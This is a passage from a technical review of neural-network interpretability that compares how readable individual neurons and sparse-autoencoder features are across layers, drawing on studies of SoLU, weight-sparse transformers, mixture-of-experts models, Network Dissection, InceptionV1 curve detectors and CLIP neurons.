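A neuron can also have a clear effect but confusing inputs. If a late neuron raises the probability of one word in many different contexts, a list of those contexts looks like a mixture of meanings. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions based on the tokens a neuron promotes with the usual ones, which are based on the inputs that activate it. The usual descriptions were better at predicting what activates a neuron, and those based on promoted tokens were generally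 better at predicting its effect on the model's text. When the researchers read the promoted tokens directly from the weights, the descriptions predicted effects better in deeper layers. A method that uses only inputs may therefore underrate late neurons in particular.

High scores are unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons were active on all text that referred to the concept in OpenAI's description, and on no other text. Even the descriptions with the most confident scores had high error rates. Interventions also showed that the neurons had little or no causal role in how the model handled those concepts. The scores may be unreliable partly because the explainer sees only the strongest activations, and the test text usually contains many strong activations as well. Choi and colleagues scored each description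 on 20 of the most activating excerpts and only five random ones, and found "bible" neurons in Llama that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

If interference determines whether features share neurons, an architecture that makes sharing more costly should produce more readable neurons. Elhage and colleagues tried this in *Softmax Linear Units*, the 2022 study behind the rough map of early, middle and late layers. They replaced GeLU with an activation function called SoLU:

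$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which gives each neuron a share of a fixed total. The largest values get by far the largest shares, so neurons compete with each other. In a layer of four neurons:

| Incoming values | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

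The first two inputs are both vectors of length 4. SoLU leaves the one aligned with a single neuron almost intact and shrinks the one spread over four neurons to a length of 1. GeLU would barely change either. A feature with its own neuron therefore has a much stronger signal after SoLU than one spread over several. The third input shows that strong neurons also suppress weak ones.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed as if they were 30–50% smaller. With a LayerNorm added after SoLU, the models performed as well as ordinary ones at every size from 1 to 64 layers.

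Three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model for interpretability, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one to two minutes looking at about 20 passages where it was highly active. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard.

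In the 64-layer model, 33% of ordinary neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons passed. With 60 neurons from each, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU works differently in very deep networks. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU wasn't responsible for the whole gain.

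The raters' results are averages over whole models, so they don't show differences between layers. But the team also reported that SoLU made an especially large difference in the early layers. Despite considerable effort, they had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models, including those in the first MLP layer. In SoLU models they easily understood many, including the neurons for "die" in different languages. This observation is informal, but the researchers had studied both kinds of model closely.

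The raters' result fits the heavy sharing that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers better than OpenAI's high scores for early neurons in GPT-2 XL. It can be partly reconciled with OpenAI's scores. A few hundred well-described neurons are a tiny part of GPT-2 XL's early layers, so someone who examined early neurons at random would rarely find one. OpenAI's correlation score also gives partial credit for predicting part of a neuron's activity, whereas the raters' test was pass or fail.

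### Features hidden in small activations

The extra LayerNorm may have restored performance by letting features share neurons again. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list and divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size. It turns both (2, 1, 2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) into (1, −1, 1, −1), before any learned rescaling. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge it, as long as no strong single-neuron feature is also present.

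Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate the activations that people examine, which come from before the LayerNorm. The other features are represented by small activations that are easy to overlook. To check this, one researcher classified about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The classification wasn't blinded and covered only one neuron.

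Performance dropped without LayerNorm and recovered with it, which is moderate evidence that ordinary models depend on superposition. It also means that the rise from 35% to 60% may exaggerate how much SoLU reduced sharing. Some features moved to their own neurons, while others probably became harder to find.

The team later warned that the strongest activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is highly active. They had hoped that such neurons would usually keep that meaning at weaker activations, but further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about models designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU is such a design, so the ratings probably overstate how many of its neurons have one meaning. The warning also applies to the GPT-2 XL and Llama scores, though less strongly, because those models weren't designed that way.

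### Removing most of the weights

Limiting the connections between neurons is a more drastic way to discourage unrelated features from sharing a neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron that could read from 2,000 dimensions of the residual stream would then have two inputs on average, far fewer than it would need to detect fifty unrelated phrases.

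The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could do the task when every other component was fixed at its average activation. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

The solution to the quotation task depends on two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive after either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The mechanism needs only nine connections. Neurons with a clear meaning can therefore form in the first MLP layer, although Gao and colleagues chose this task partly because its solution looked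 simple.

Even these models aren't fully monosemantic. When the team examined components of the quotation mechanism on all kinds of code, only some had exactly one meaning. On harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several components that also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing of components between concepts may be useful even here, or that their models were simply too narrow. Widening a model without adding connections made its predictions better and its mechanisms simpler. In Pythia, by contrast, common phrases didn't get their own neurons even when there were many more neurons. The widened models also have fewer connections per neuron, so the extra neurons may not be the only cause of the improvement.

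*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work from neurons to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which wasn't true of the weights in ordinary models such as Pythia 70M. This approach is unlikely to be used for the most capable models, since Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

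### Splitting layers into experts

Mixture-of-experts models are a more practical test, because developers already use them widely for efficiency. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found them more monosemantic than dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. Herbst and colleagues, whose probing study found cleaner single neurons in experts than in ordinary layers, also tested whether size explains the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion parameters on each token, and the dense OLMo-7B uses seven times as many. Single neurons predicted concepts better in OLMoE, so the advantage doesn't come from using more parameters, although the two models' training also differs. Among the mixture-of-experts models, neurons were least clean in Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to a quarter of its experts, and cleaner in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends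 each token to about 6%.

Herbst and colleagues then asked a language model to describe whole experts instead of neurons. A second model used each description to judge whether the expert had a large effect in each of twenty passages. The expert did in ten of them, and other experts in the same layer did in the other ten. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, with similarly high scores in all the layers tested. The test is fairly lenient, since answering "yes" to all twenty passages would give an F1 score of 0.67. It also tests a description of what the whole expert does, which can be accurate even if the neurons inside are polysemantic.

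The experts in these models are about equally easy to describe at every depth tested, but their functions still change with depth, much as the functions of layers do in ordinary transformers. In OLMoE, an expert in layer 1 handles the endings of chemical names such as "glutamine", one in layer 4 responds mostly to legal and patent documents, and one in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The tokens that an expert promotes also become much more specialised in the late layers.

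### How much of the depth pattern is architecture

The SoLU experiment is some evidence against the enumeration hypothesis. Each pair of models had the same number of layers and neurons and was trained on the same data, so the ratio of possible features to neurons was presumably about the same. If that ratio determined which features get their own neurons, changing the activation function should have made little difference. The interference account predicts a change, because SoLU weakens any feature spread over several neurons. The hidden features weaken this argument but probably don't defeat it, since some early neurons did become easier to understand.

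Weight-sparse and mixture-of-experts models provide less decisive evidence. Both designs make it harder for features to share neurons, but a wide sparse model also has more neurons per connection, and the cleaner neurons in experts are consistent with either explanation.

Nobody has rated neurons layer by layer in two models that differ only in architecture. Ratings change with depth differently in GPT-2 XL, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but this could be due to training data or size as much as architecture. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 use the same kind of gated neuron, yet *NeuronScope*'s scores dip a third of the way through one and stay flat in the other. The best evidence that architecture affects depth comes from early layers. SoLU seems to have helped most there, and the OPT model with a different placement of LayerNorm lacked the selective early neurons found in the other OPT models. Whether early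 neurons are readable may therefore depend heavily on design choices unrelated to how many features those layers represent.

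## Neurons in image networks

Image networks provide a separate test of the two accounts, because their early features seem to be few and simple: edges, colours and short curves. Most of the networks that researchers have examined neuron by neuron are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small weight patterns over the image, and each pattern produces a map of how well it matches at every position. Researchers call such a pattern a unit, filter or channel, but it works as a single neuron copied across the image.

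The enumeration hypothesis predicts that the earliest layers have the largest share of dedicated neurons. The interference account predicts much the same for image networks, because edges are common, often occur together and vary in strength. Finding mostly dedicated neurons in early layers therefore wouldn't favour either account, but finding many neurons there that each represent several features would count against both.

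### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched neurons automatically to a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. They merged several image collections in which most concepts had labels for individual pixels. For each neuron, they then did the following:

1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions.
2. Mark the regions of each image where the neuron is above that level.
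3. Compare the marked regions with the regions that show each concept.
4. Give the neuron the concept with the best overlap, and count it as a detector if the overlap is above 0.04.

The overlap is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the marked regions and the concept}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

This test can be very lenient. If a concept covers the same total area as the neuron's marked regions, the neuron passes when 8% of its marked area falls on the concept, even if the other 92% falls on something unrelated. The test can also be too strict for common concepts. For example, every pixel has one of 11 colour names, and if a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a neuron that marks only that colour still can't reach the 0.04 threshold.

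The list of concepts also favours late layers. It has 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and it has no category for edges at particular angles. As expected, the share of neurons that match a concept increases with depth in the results published online by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed the method. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, 13 of 96 neurons (14%) matched a concept, compared with 101 of 384 (26%) in the third layer and 99 of 256 (39%) in the fifth. These figures come from different versions of the network, so they are only a rough guide.

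Those 99 neurons in the fifth layer covered 61 concepts, and the 101 in the third layer covered 38, with nine neurons for grass. If neurons were scarce, we wouldn't expect a network to use nine of them for grass. But perhaps each responds to a different kind of grass, or to grass among other things, and the list of concepts is too coarse to show the difference.

### How the neurons change with depth

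People can describe what a neuron responds to without choosing from a fixed list. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues used short descriptions that people had written after looking at the image patches that most activated each neuron. Other raters then judged whether the descriptions were valid. The table shows the results for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, leaving out the few neurons for materials.

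| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable | For colours or textures | For objects, parts or scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 26 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 137 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 158 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 151 |

In later layers, the concepts shift from colours and textures to objects. The share of interpretable neurons also mostly rises, although under the enumeration hypothesis it should fall. However, the raters saw only the strongest activations, so they could easily have missed a neuron's other meanings. Objects may also be easier to name than textures. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions of interpretable neurons in the fifth layer and 82% in the first.

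*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later found the same shift in a larger classifier, VGG-16. Instead of human labels, the study used a segmentation model, which labels the pixels of any image. The last convolutional layer had neurons for 51 kinds of object, compared with 28 two layers earlier.

A network that generates pictures of kitchens runs in the opposite direction to a classifier, starting from random numbers and ending with pixels. The fifth of its 15 layers had the widest variety of neurons for objects and their parts. The first six layers each have 512 neurons, so width can't explain the rise in variety up to the fifth. These neurons don't seem tied to a fixed distance from the input, which makes it more likely that what a layer has to represent matters more than its depth.

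Bau and Zhu's team also removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The four that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Neurons that mattered for many scene types matched concepts better than those that mattered for one or none. This fits the interference account, in which important features are the most likely to get their own neurons. But it's only a correlation, and a neuron that responds to trees is bound to be useful for many scenes.

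### How selective is an object detector?

One neuron in VGG-16 responded to airplanes, although none of the network's training labels named them. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, two of them airplanes. A threshold on the neuron's activation separated airplanes from other images with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups.

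A neuron that detects airplanes with 85.6% accuracy is much less selective than it sounds. If it were right on 85.6% of images with airplanes and 85.6% of images without them, its activation would still exceed the threshold on 14.4% of the images without airplanes. Since only about one image in 500 shows an airplane, about 84 of every 85 images above the threshold would show something else.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same problem more generally when they measured how well supposed object detectors in VGG-16 and another classifier, GoogLeNet, identified their objects. The neurons missed many examples or responded to many images of other things. A match in *Network Dissection* is therefore good evidence that a neuron is related to a concept, but weak evidence that it is monosemantic and even weaker evidence that it is dedicated.

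### Rotating the neuron axes

An influential earlier study claimed that individual neurons in late layers were no more interpretable than random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth layer of AlexNet. They replaced $f(x)$, the list of 256 activations at one position, with $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. Each new value is a weighted sum of all 256 activations, but the rotation loses no information.

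After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can work with the rotated layer. They retrained the layers above it both ways, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

So the neuron axes are special in that layer, and Gurnee and colleagues later found the same in Pythia with a similar control. But the test can't rule out superposition, because a random rotation mixes all 256 neurons and would also destroy a code in which each feature used only two or three of them.

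How well features align with neurons also depends on how a network is trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training, substantially reduced the number of concepts that individual neurons detected, although the network had the same number of neurons and slightly higher accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its features away from the neurons more easily. The ratio of features to neurons can't easily explain this reduction, just as it couldn't explain the effect of SoLU in language models.

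### An inventory of early vision

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of neurons in early layers. It covers all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and sorts them into families based on the images that activated each neuron, images optimised to activate it, and its connections to the layers before and after.

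Most neurons in the first layer detect either an edge at a certain angle or a contrast between two colours. Some second-layer neurons respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker, by combining first-layer neurons that each respond to only one of the two cases. About a quarter of third-layer neurons detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer has neurons that detect small circles and triangles, and the fifth has neurons that detect spirals, fur and the boundaries of objects.

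The inventory supports the idea that early features form a few families, but the families are harder to list in advance than they seem. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, a feature the researchers hadn't expected. Within a family, angle, size and colour vary continuously, so the number of features depends on how finely we divide the family.

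By the fifth layer, many neurons were hard to describe. Some seemed to be intermediate steps toward detecting particular animal parts but still responded to many other things. Olah and colleagues also found that *Network Dissection* gave misleading labels in this layer. It weakly matched apparent curve and boundary detectors to objects, and it labelled a neuron that seemed to respond to left-pointing whiskers as a cat detector. The inventory is also limited, because its families are informal and the team spent only a few minutes on many neurons.

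### Curve detectors that no neuron shows

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Curve detectors were probably the best understood neurons in the network. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, but for some orientations no neuron responded strongly. The autoencoder found features for several of these missing orientations.

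Gorton also found that some neurons mixed several features. One fifth-layer neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, as one would expect if the network represents the two orientations separately.

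A second-layer neuron that Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify split into separate features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and edges. Superposition therefore seems to occur even in early vision, where the features look simple.

Many features in the fifth layer are also spread across its branches, which process patches of different sizes. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay in one branch until an autoencoder trained on all the branches together showed the spread. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers as well.

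Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't estimate how common sharing is. An autoencoder could also divide a continuous property such as orientation more finely than the network does. Still, the examples are a problem for the simplest version of the enumeration hypothesis. Its defenders could reply that early layers in image networks are small too. The first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 neurons in total, about an eighth as many as a single MLP layer in Pythia 1B, so even a small set of features could outnumber the neurons.

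### A polysemanticity score for two late layers

The enumeration hypothesis gets some support from Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They studied ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose main part has four stages, and compared the last two, called layer3 and layer4. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted the patches to vectors with another network, and sorted them into two to five groups. The neuron's score is the product of three numbers:

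$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D.$$

$\hat S$ measures how well separated the groups are, $\hat Q$ how closely they correspond to the image classes, and $\hat D$ how clearly each group matches a single phrase. Each number compares the neuron with a random baseline and equals 0.5 at chance, so a neuron at chance on all three has an overall score of 0.125.

The median score of neurons in layer4 was above the 75th percentile of layer3. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, gave a p-value far below one in a million. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the score measures polysemanticity.

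Two of the three components give higher scores to groups that have names. The highest-scoring layer3 neurons responded to textures and simple patterns, which occur in many classes of image, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces and car wheels. A layer3 neuron that mixed two unrelated textures could therefore score low. The same bias towards nameable content could explain why Zhou and colleagues found more interpretable neurons in later layers while Gupta and Kumar found more polysemantic neurons there.

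The baseline for $\hat S$ rotates the patch vectors at random, which preserves the distances between them and so can't change how well separated the groups are. It's hard to see, then, how $\hat S$ could perfectly distinguish real neurons from the baseline, as Gupta and Kumar report for layer4. The ranking of neurons was also unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.42 between rankings based on 40 patches and on 50.

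The team also pasted new patches into images for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same group raised the neuron's activation, while one from the neuron's other group lowered it, which is unexpected if the neuron responds to both. The study covers only two late stages, so it doesn't show how early vision compares. Overall, it is weak evidence that sharing increases with depth.

### Neurons for people in CLIP

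Some neurons in late layers are specific to abstract concepts. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons near the end of CLIP's image network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of its written name. The first one they found responds to Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, also mentions neurons for concepts such as geographical regions, facial expressions and religious imagery.

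CLIP could recognise far more people and characters than it could give separate neurons to, so if the enumeration hypothesis is right, few of them should have one. The examples are consistent with this, because Goh and colleagues looked for striking neurons and didn't measure how common such neurons are at each depth. They also show that a layer with a vast number of possible features can have neurons for a few of them. Which features get neurons could depend on importance. Donald Trump, for example, has a neuron and presumably appears in a great many captions.

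Even these neurons aren't strictly monosemantic. The Trump neuron also responds to Mike Pence, though more weakly, and contributes to how the network represents him. Some neurons also behave differently at medium activations than at strong ones.

### Layers of different widths

The MLP layers of a standard language model all have the same number of neurons, so only the features change with depth. In a convolutional network, the number of neurons usually changes too. AlexNet has 96 neurons in its first layer, 384 in its third and 256 in its fifth. If the share of dedicated neurons differs between two layers, the cause could be the number of features, the number of neurons, or both.

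Width also affects comparisons between networks. Zhou and colleagues found detectors for more concepts in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet than in the last convolutional layer of any other architecture they tested. When they divided by the number of neurons, VGG came first.

Comparing layers of equal width partly avoids the problem. The second and fifth layers of AlexNet both have 256 neurons, and raters found 49% of the neurons interpretable in the second layer and 76% in the fifth. So width alone can't explain why raters find more of the later neurons interpretable, though their preference for content they can name still might.

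Zhou and colleagues also changed the width directly, by removing AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripling the fifth convolutional layer to 768 neurons. Accuracy barely changed, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, made little difference. This is the best support for the enumeration hypothesis from image networks, because we would expect this result if the layer had a limited set of useful features and eventually enough neurons for them. But the limit could also come from the list of concepts or from the rest of the network, since they widened only the fifth layer.

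A classifier that only has to choose between a few hundred kinds of scene plausibly has a limited set of late features. The set may shrink towards the output, in which case clean late neurons would be consistent with the enumeration hypothesis. A language model has to choose between tens of thousands of tokens in almost any context, so its late layers probably need many more features. The rise in readable neurons with depth in AlexNet is therefore weak evidence for a similar rise in language models.

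## Sparse autoencoder features across depth

Counts, probes and ratings can show that a layer has no neuron for a feature, but not whether the layer represents the feature in some other way. A sparse autoencoder can help determine this. Gorton used one to find missing curve detectors in an image network. If a feature has no neuron of its own but appears as a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, the layer represents it with neurons it shares with other features.

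### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first record a layer's activations on a very large number of tokens. For each token, these form a vector $x$. An encoder compares $x$ with a set of patterns $e_i$, one for each feature in the dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

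Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $c_i$ and $b$ are biases. The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has entries. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version at Anthropic in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest features on each token.

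The penalty matters because different sets of features can produce the same activations in a crowded layer. In the earlier example, two neurons represent three features, with A along $(1, 0)$, B along $(0, 1)$ and C along $(0.7, 0.7)$. If the activations are $(0.7, 0.7)$, the cause could be C alone or A and B together at a strength of 0.7 each. Both explanations rebuild $x$ exactly, but the penalty is $0.99\lambda$ for C and $1.4\lambda$ for A and B, so training favours C. This is the right choice if features rarely occur together, but it is a mistake when A and B are both present.

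### Comparing features with neurons

The most careful comparison of features with neurons comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 3,636 were active often enough to study. One researcher rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples covered the whole range from weak to strong activations, so a neuron couldn't score well on its strongest examples alone. The researchers considered a score above 8 fairly interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater couldn't guess what a typical neuron represented.

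One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons and found only one passage in Arabic. At least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the feature's direction, and the neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

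This result qualifies the interference account's prediction that languages get their own neurons. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because a text is rarely in two languages at once. Arabic is also rare, and the layer is small. But Pythia 70M, another small model, has a German neuron, so being a language doesn't determine whether a feature gets its own neuron.

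Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Another Claude model described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations. Its predictions were considerably better for the features. The researchers also inspected 50 of each, and the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

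They then checked whether the features were copies of neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled, no earlier neuron had a correlation above 0.3. This is good evidence that few features in the dictionary correspond to one neuron, but it may understate how many neurons have a single meaning. If a neuron responds to all French text and the dictionary divides French into $m$ equally common, non-overlapping features, each feature has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the neuron. With twelve such features, the correlation is about 0.29, so none of them would pass the 0.3 threshold even though the neuron has a single meaning.

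Neither study compares features across layers. Bricken and colleagues' model has only one MLP layer, and Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model because they expected to find abstract features there.

Autoencoders also can't separate features that a layer has merged completely. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, where exactly one is present at a time and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss is therefore lower when the neuron has two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. Since the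 neuron has the same value for A and B, no dictionary could separate them. The team arrived at this argument after training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and finding that the neurons still weren't monosemantic. A feature that is missing from both the neurons and the dictionary could therefore be absent, merged with another, or too rare for the dictionary to include.

### Explanation scores by depth

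Public dictionaries now cover every layer of several models, including Google's Gemma 2 models (Gemma Scope) and Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope). In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe features from dictionaries for both model families. A second model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the right ones. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

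| Unit | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features, largest dictionary | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Features, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | not reported |
| Neurons, keeping the 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Directions chosen at random | 0.55 | not reported |

These are median scores for residual-stream features and for neurons. The examples covered all activation levels, which is a harder test than the one Transluce used for Llama's neurons and probably partly explains the neurons' low scores here.

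In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that the scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. The low early scores are surprising if early features are a small set of simple things. One first-layer feature had a description covering nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, which is hardly more useful than "nouns". The comparison is imperfect because the average number of active features per token ranged from 30 to 66 across layers. Still, the result agrees with Elhage and colleagues' experience that early neurons in ordinary models were the hardest to understand.

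The flat scores after the early layers are more informative. If features stay about equally easy to describe from there onwards, the changes in neuron ratings with depth seen in several models are less likely to come from concepts becoming harder to describe, and more likely to come from differences in how features share neurons. This argument is tentative because the neuron ratings come from other models and a different scoring method.

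By contrast, descriptions based on what a feature does to the output were better in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Whether features get easier to explain with depth therefore depends on whether we try to explain what activates them or how they affect the output.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A high explanation score doesn't show that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, the feature descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest model than in the larger ones.

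In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the autoencoder needs each token to have a consistent vector to score well, but doesn't need a trained network. A random network still carries information about which token it received, so a feature can be active only on "file", which makes it very easy to describe.

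This objection is serious for average scores but much weaker for the kinds of features found, because those differed between trained models and random copies. Heap and colleagues took the examples that most activated each feature, added up its activation on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token, and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, so later features depended less on any particular token. In the random copies, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

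Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled their model's weights. The dictionary contained many single-token features, and others that responded to arbitrary-looking parts of LaTeX or code and made no sense to the researchers. A depth profile based only on explanation scores could therefore come largely from the text, but the network seems to learn the move away from single tokens.

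Reconstruction error has the same weakness as the scores. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, it tended to fall with depth in the random copies as well as in the trained models. We therefore can't take a lower error in later layers as a sign that those layers represent fewer features.

### Where single-token features occur

Single-token features are a useful test because single tokens are the clearest case of a set that we can list. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million features from public dictionaries for six models. They counted a feature as single-token if it activated much more strongly on one whole word than on any other and variants of that word made up at least 60% of its top 20 tokens.

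In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed the test, of which 331 were in the first layer and 17 in the second. No later layer had more than four. This is weak evidence that early layers represent things that can be listed, because the result is close to being true by definition. Cho and colleagues note that the first layer's features come from before attention has moved information between positions, so the current token is nearly all there is to represent. Only 331 of that layer's 24,576 features passed, largely because the test is strict. When the researchers also accepted pieces of words, the total for the model rose from 364 to 4,227.

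In the first layer, common tokens seem to have been much more likely than rare ones to get their own feature. If each single-token feature stands for a different token, about 2% of the thousand most common tokens had one, as did about 2% of those ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 0.2% of rarer tokens. Cho and colleagues conclude that features favour the middle range, which accounted for about two-thirds of them, but that range also contains nine times as many tokens as the top thousand. The higher rate for common tokens fits the view that importance determines which features get their own representation. But the autoencoder also sees common tokens more often, so the difference could come from how it was trained and not from the network.

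These features are directions in the residual stream, not neurons, and the stream carries forward the outputs of earlier layers. In GPT-2 Small, 87% of first-layer features had no close match in the second layer's dictionary, but only 16% of second-layer features had no close match in the third. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 83% and 52%, and the unmatched share fell below 5% in later layers. Most of the features in a given layer's dictionary were therefore already present one layer earlier.

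Dictionaries trained on the output of each MLP layer show more clearly what that layer adds than dictionaries trained on the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues paired features from different layers of Gemma 2 9B and compared their descriptions. Neighbouring layers were much less similar for MLP outputs than for the residual stream, so each MLP layer seems to add a fairly distinct set of features. This resembles the OPT result, in which each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not.

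### Reading a feature from the weights

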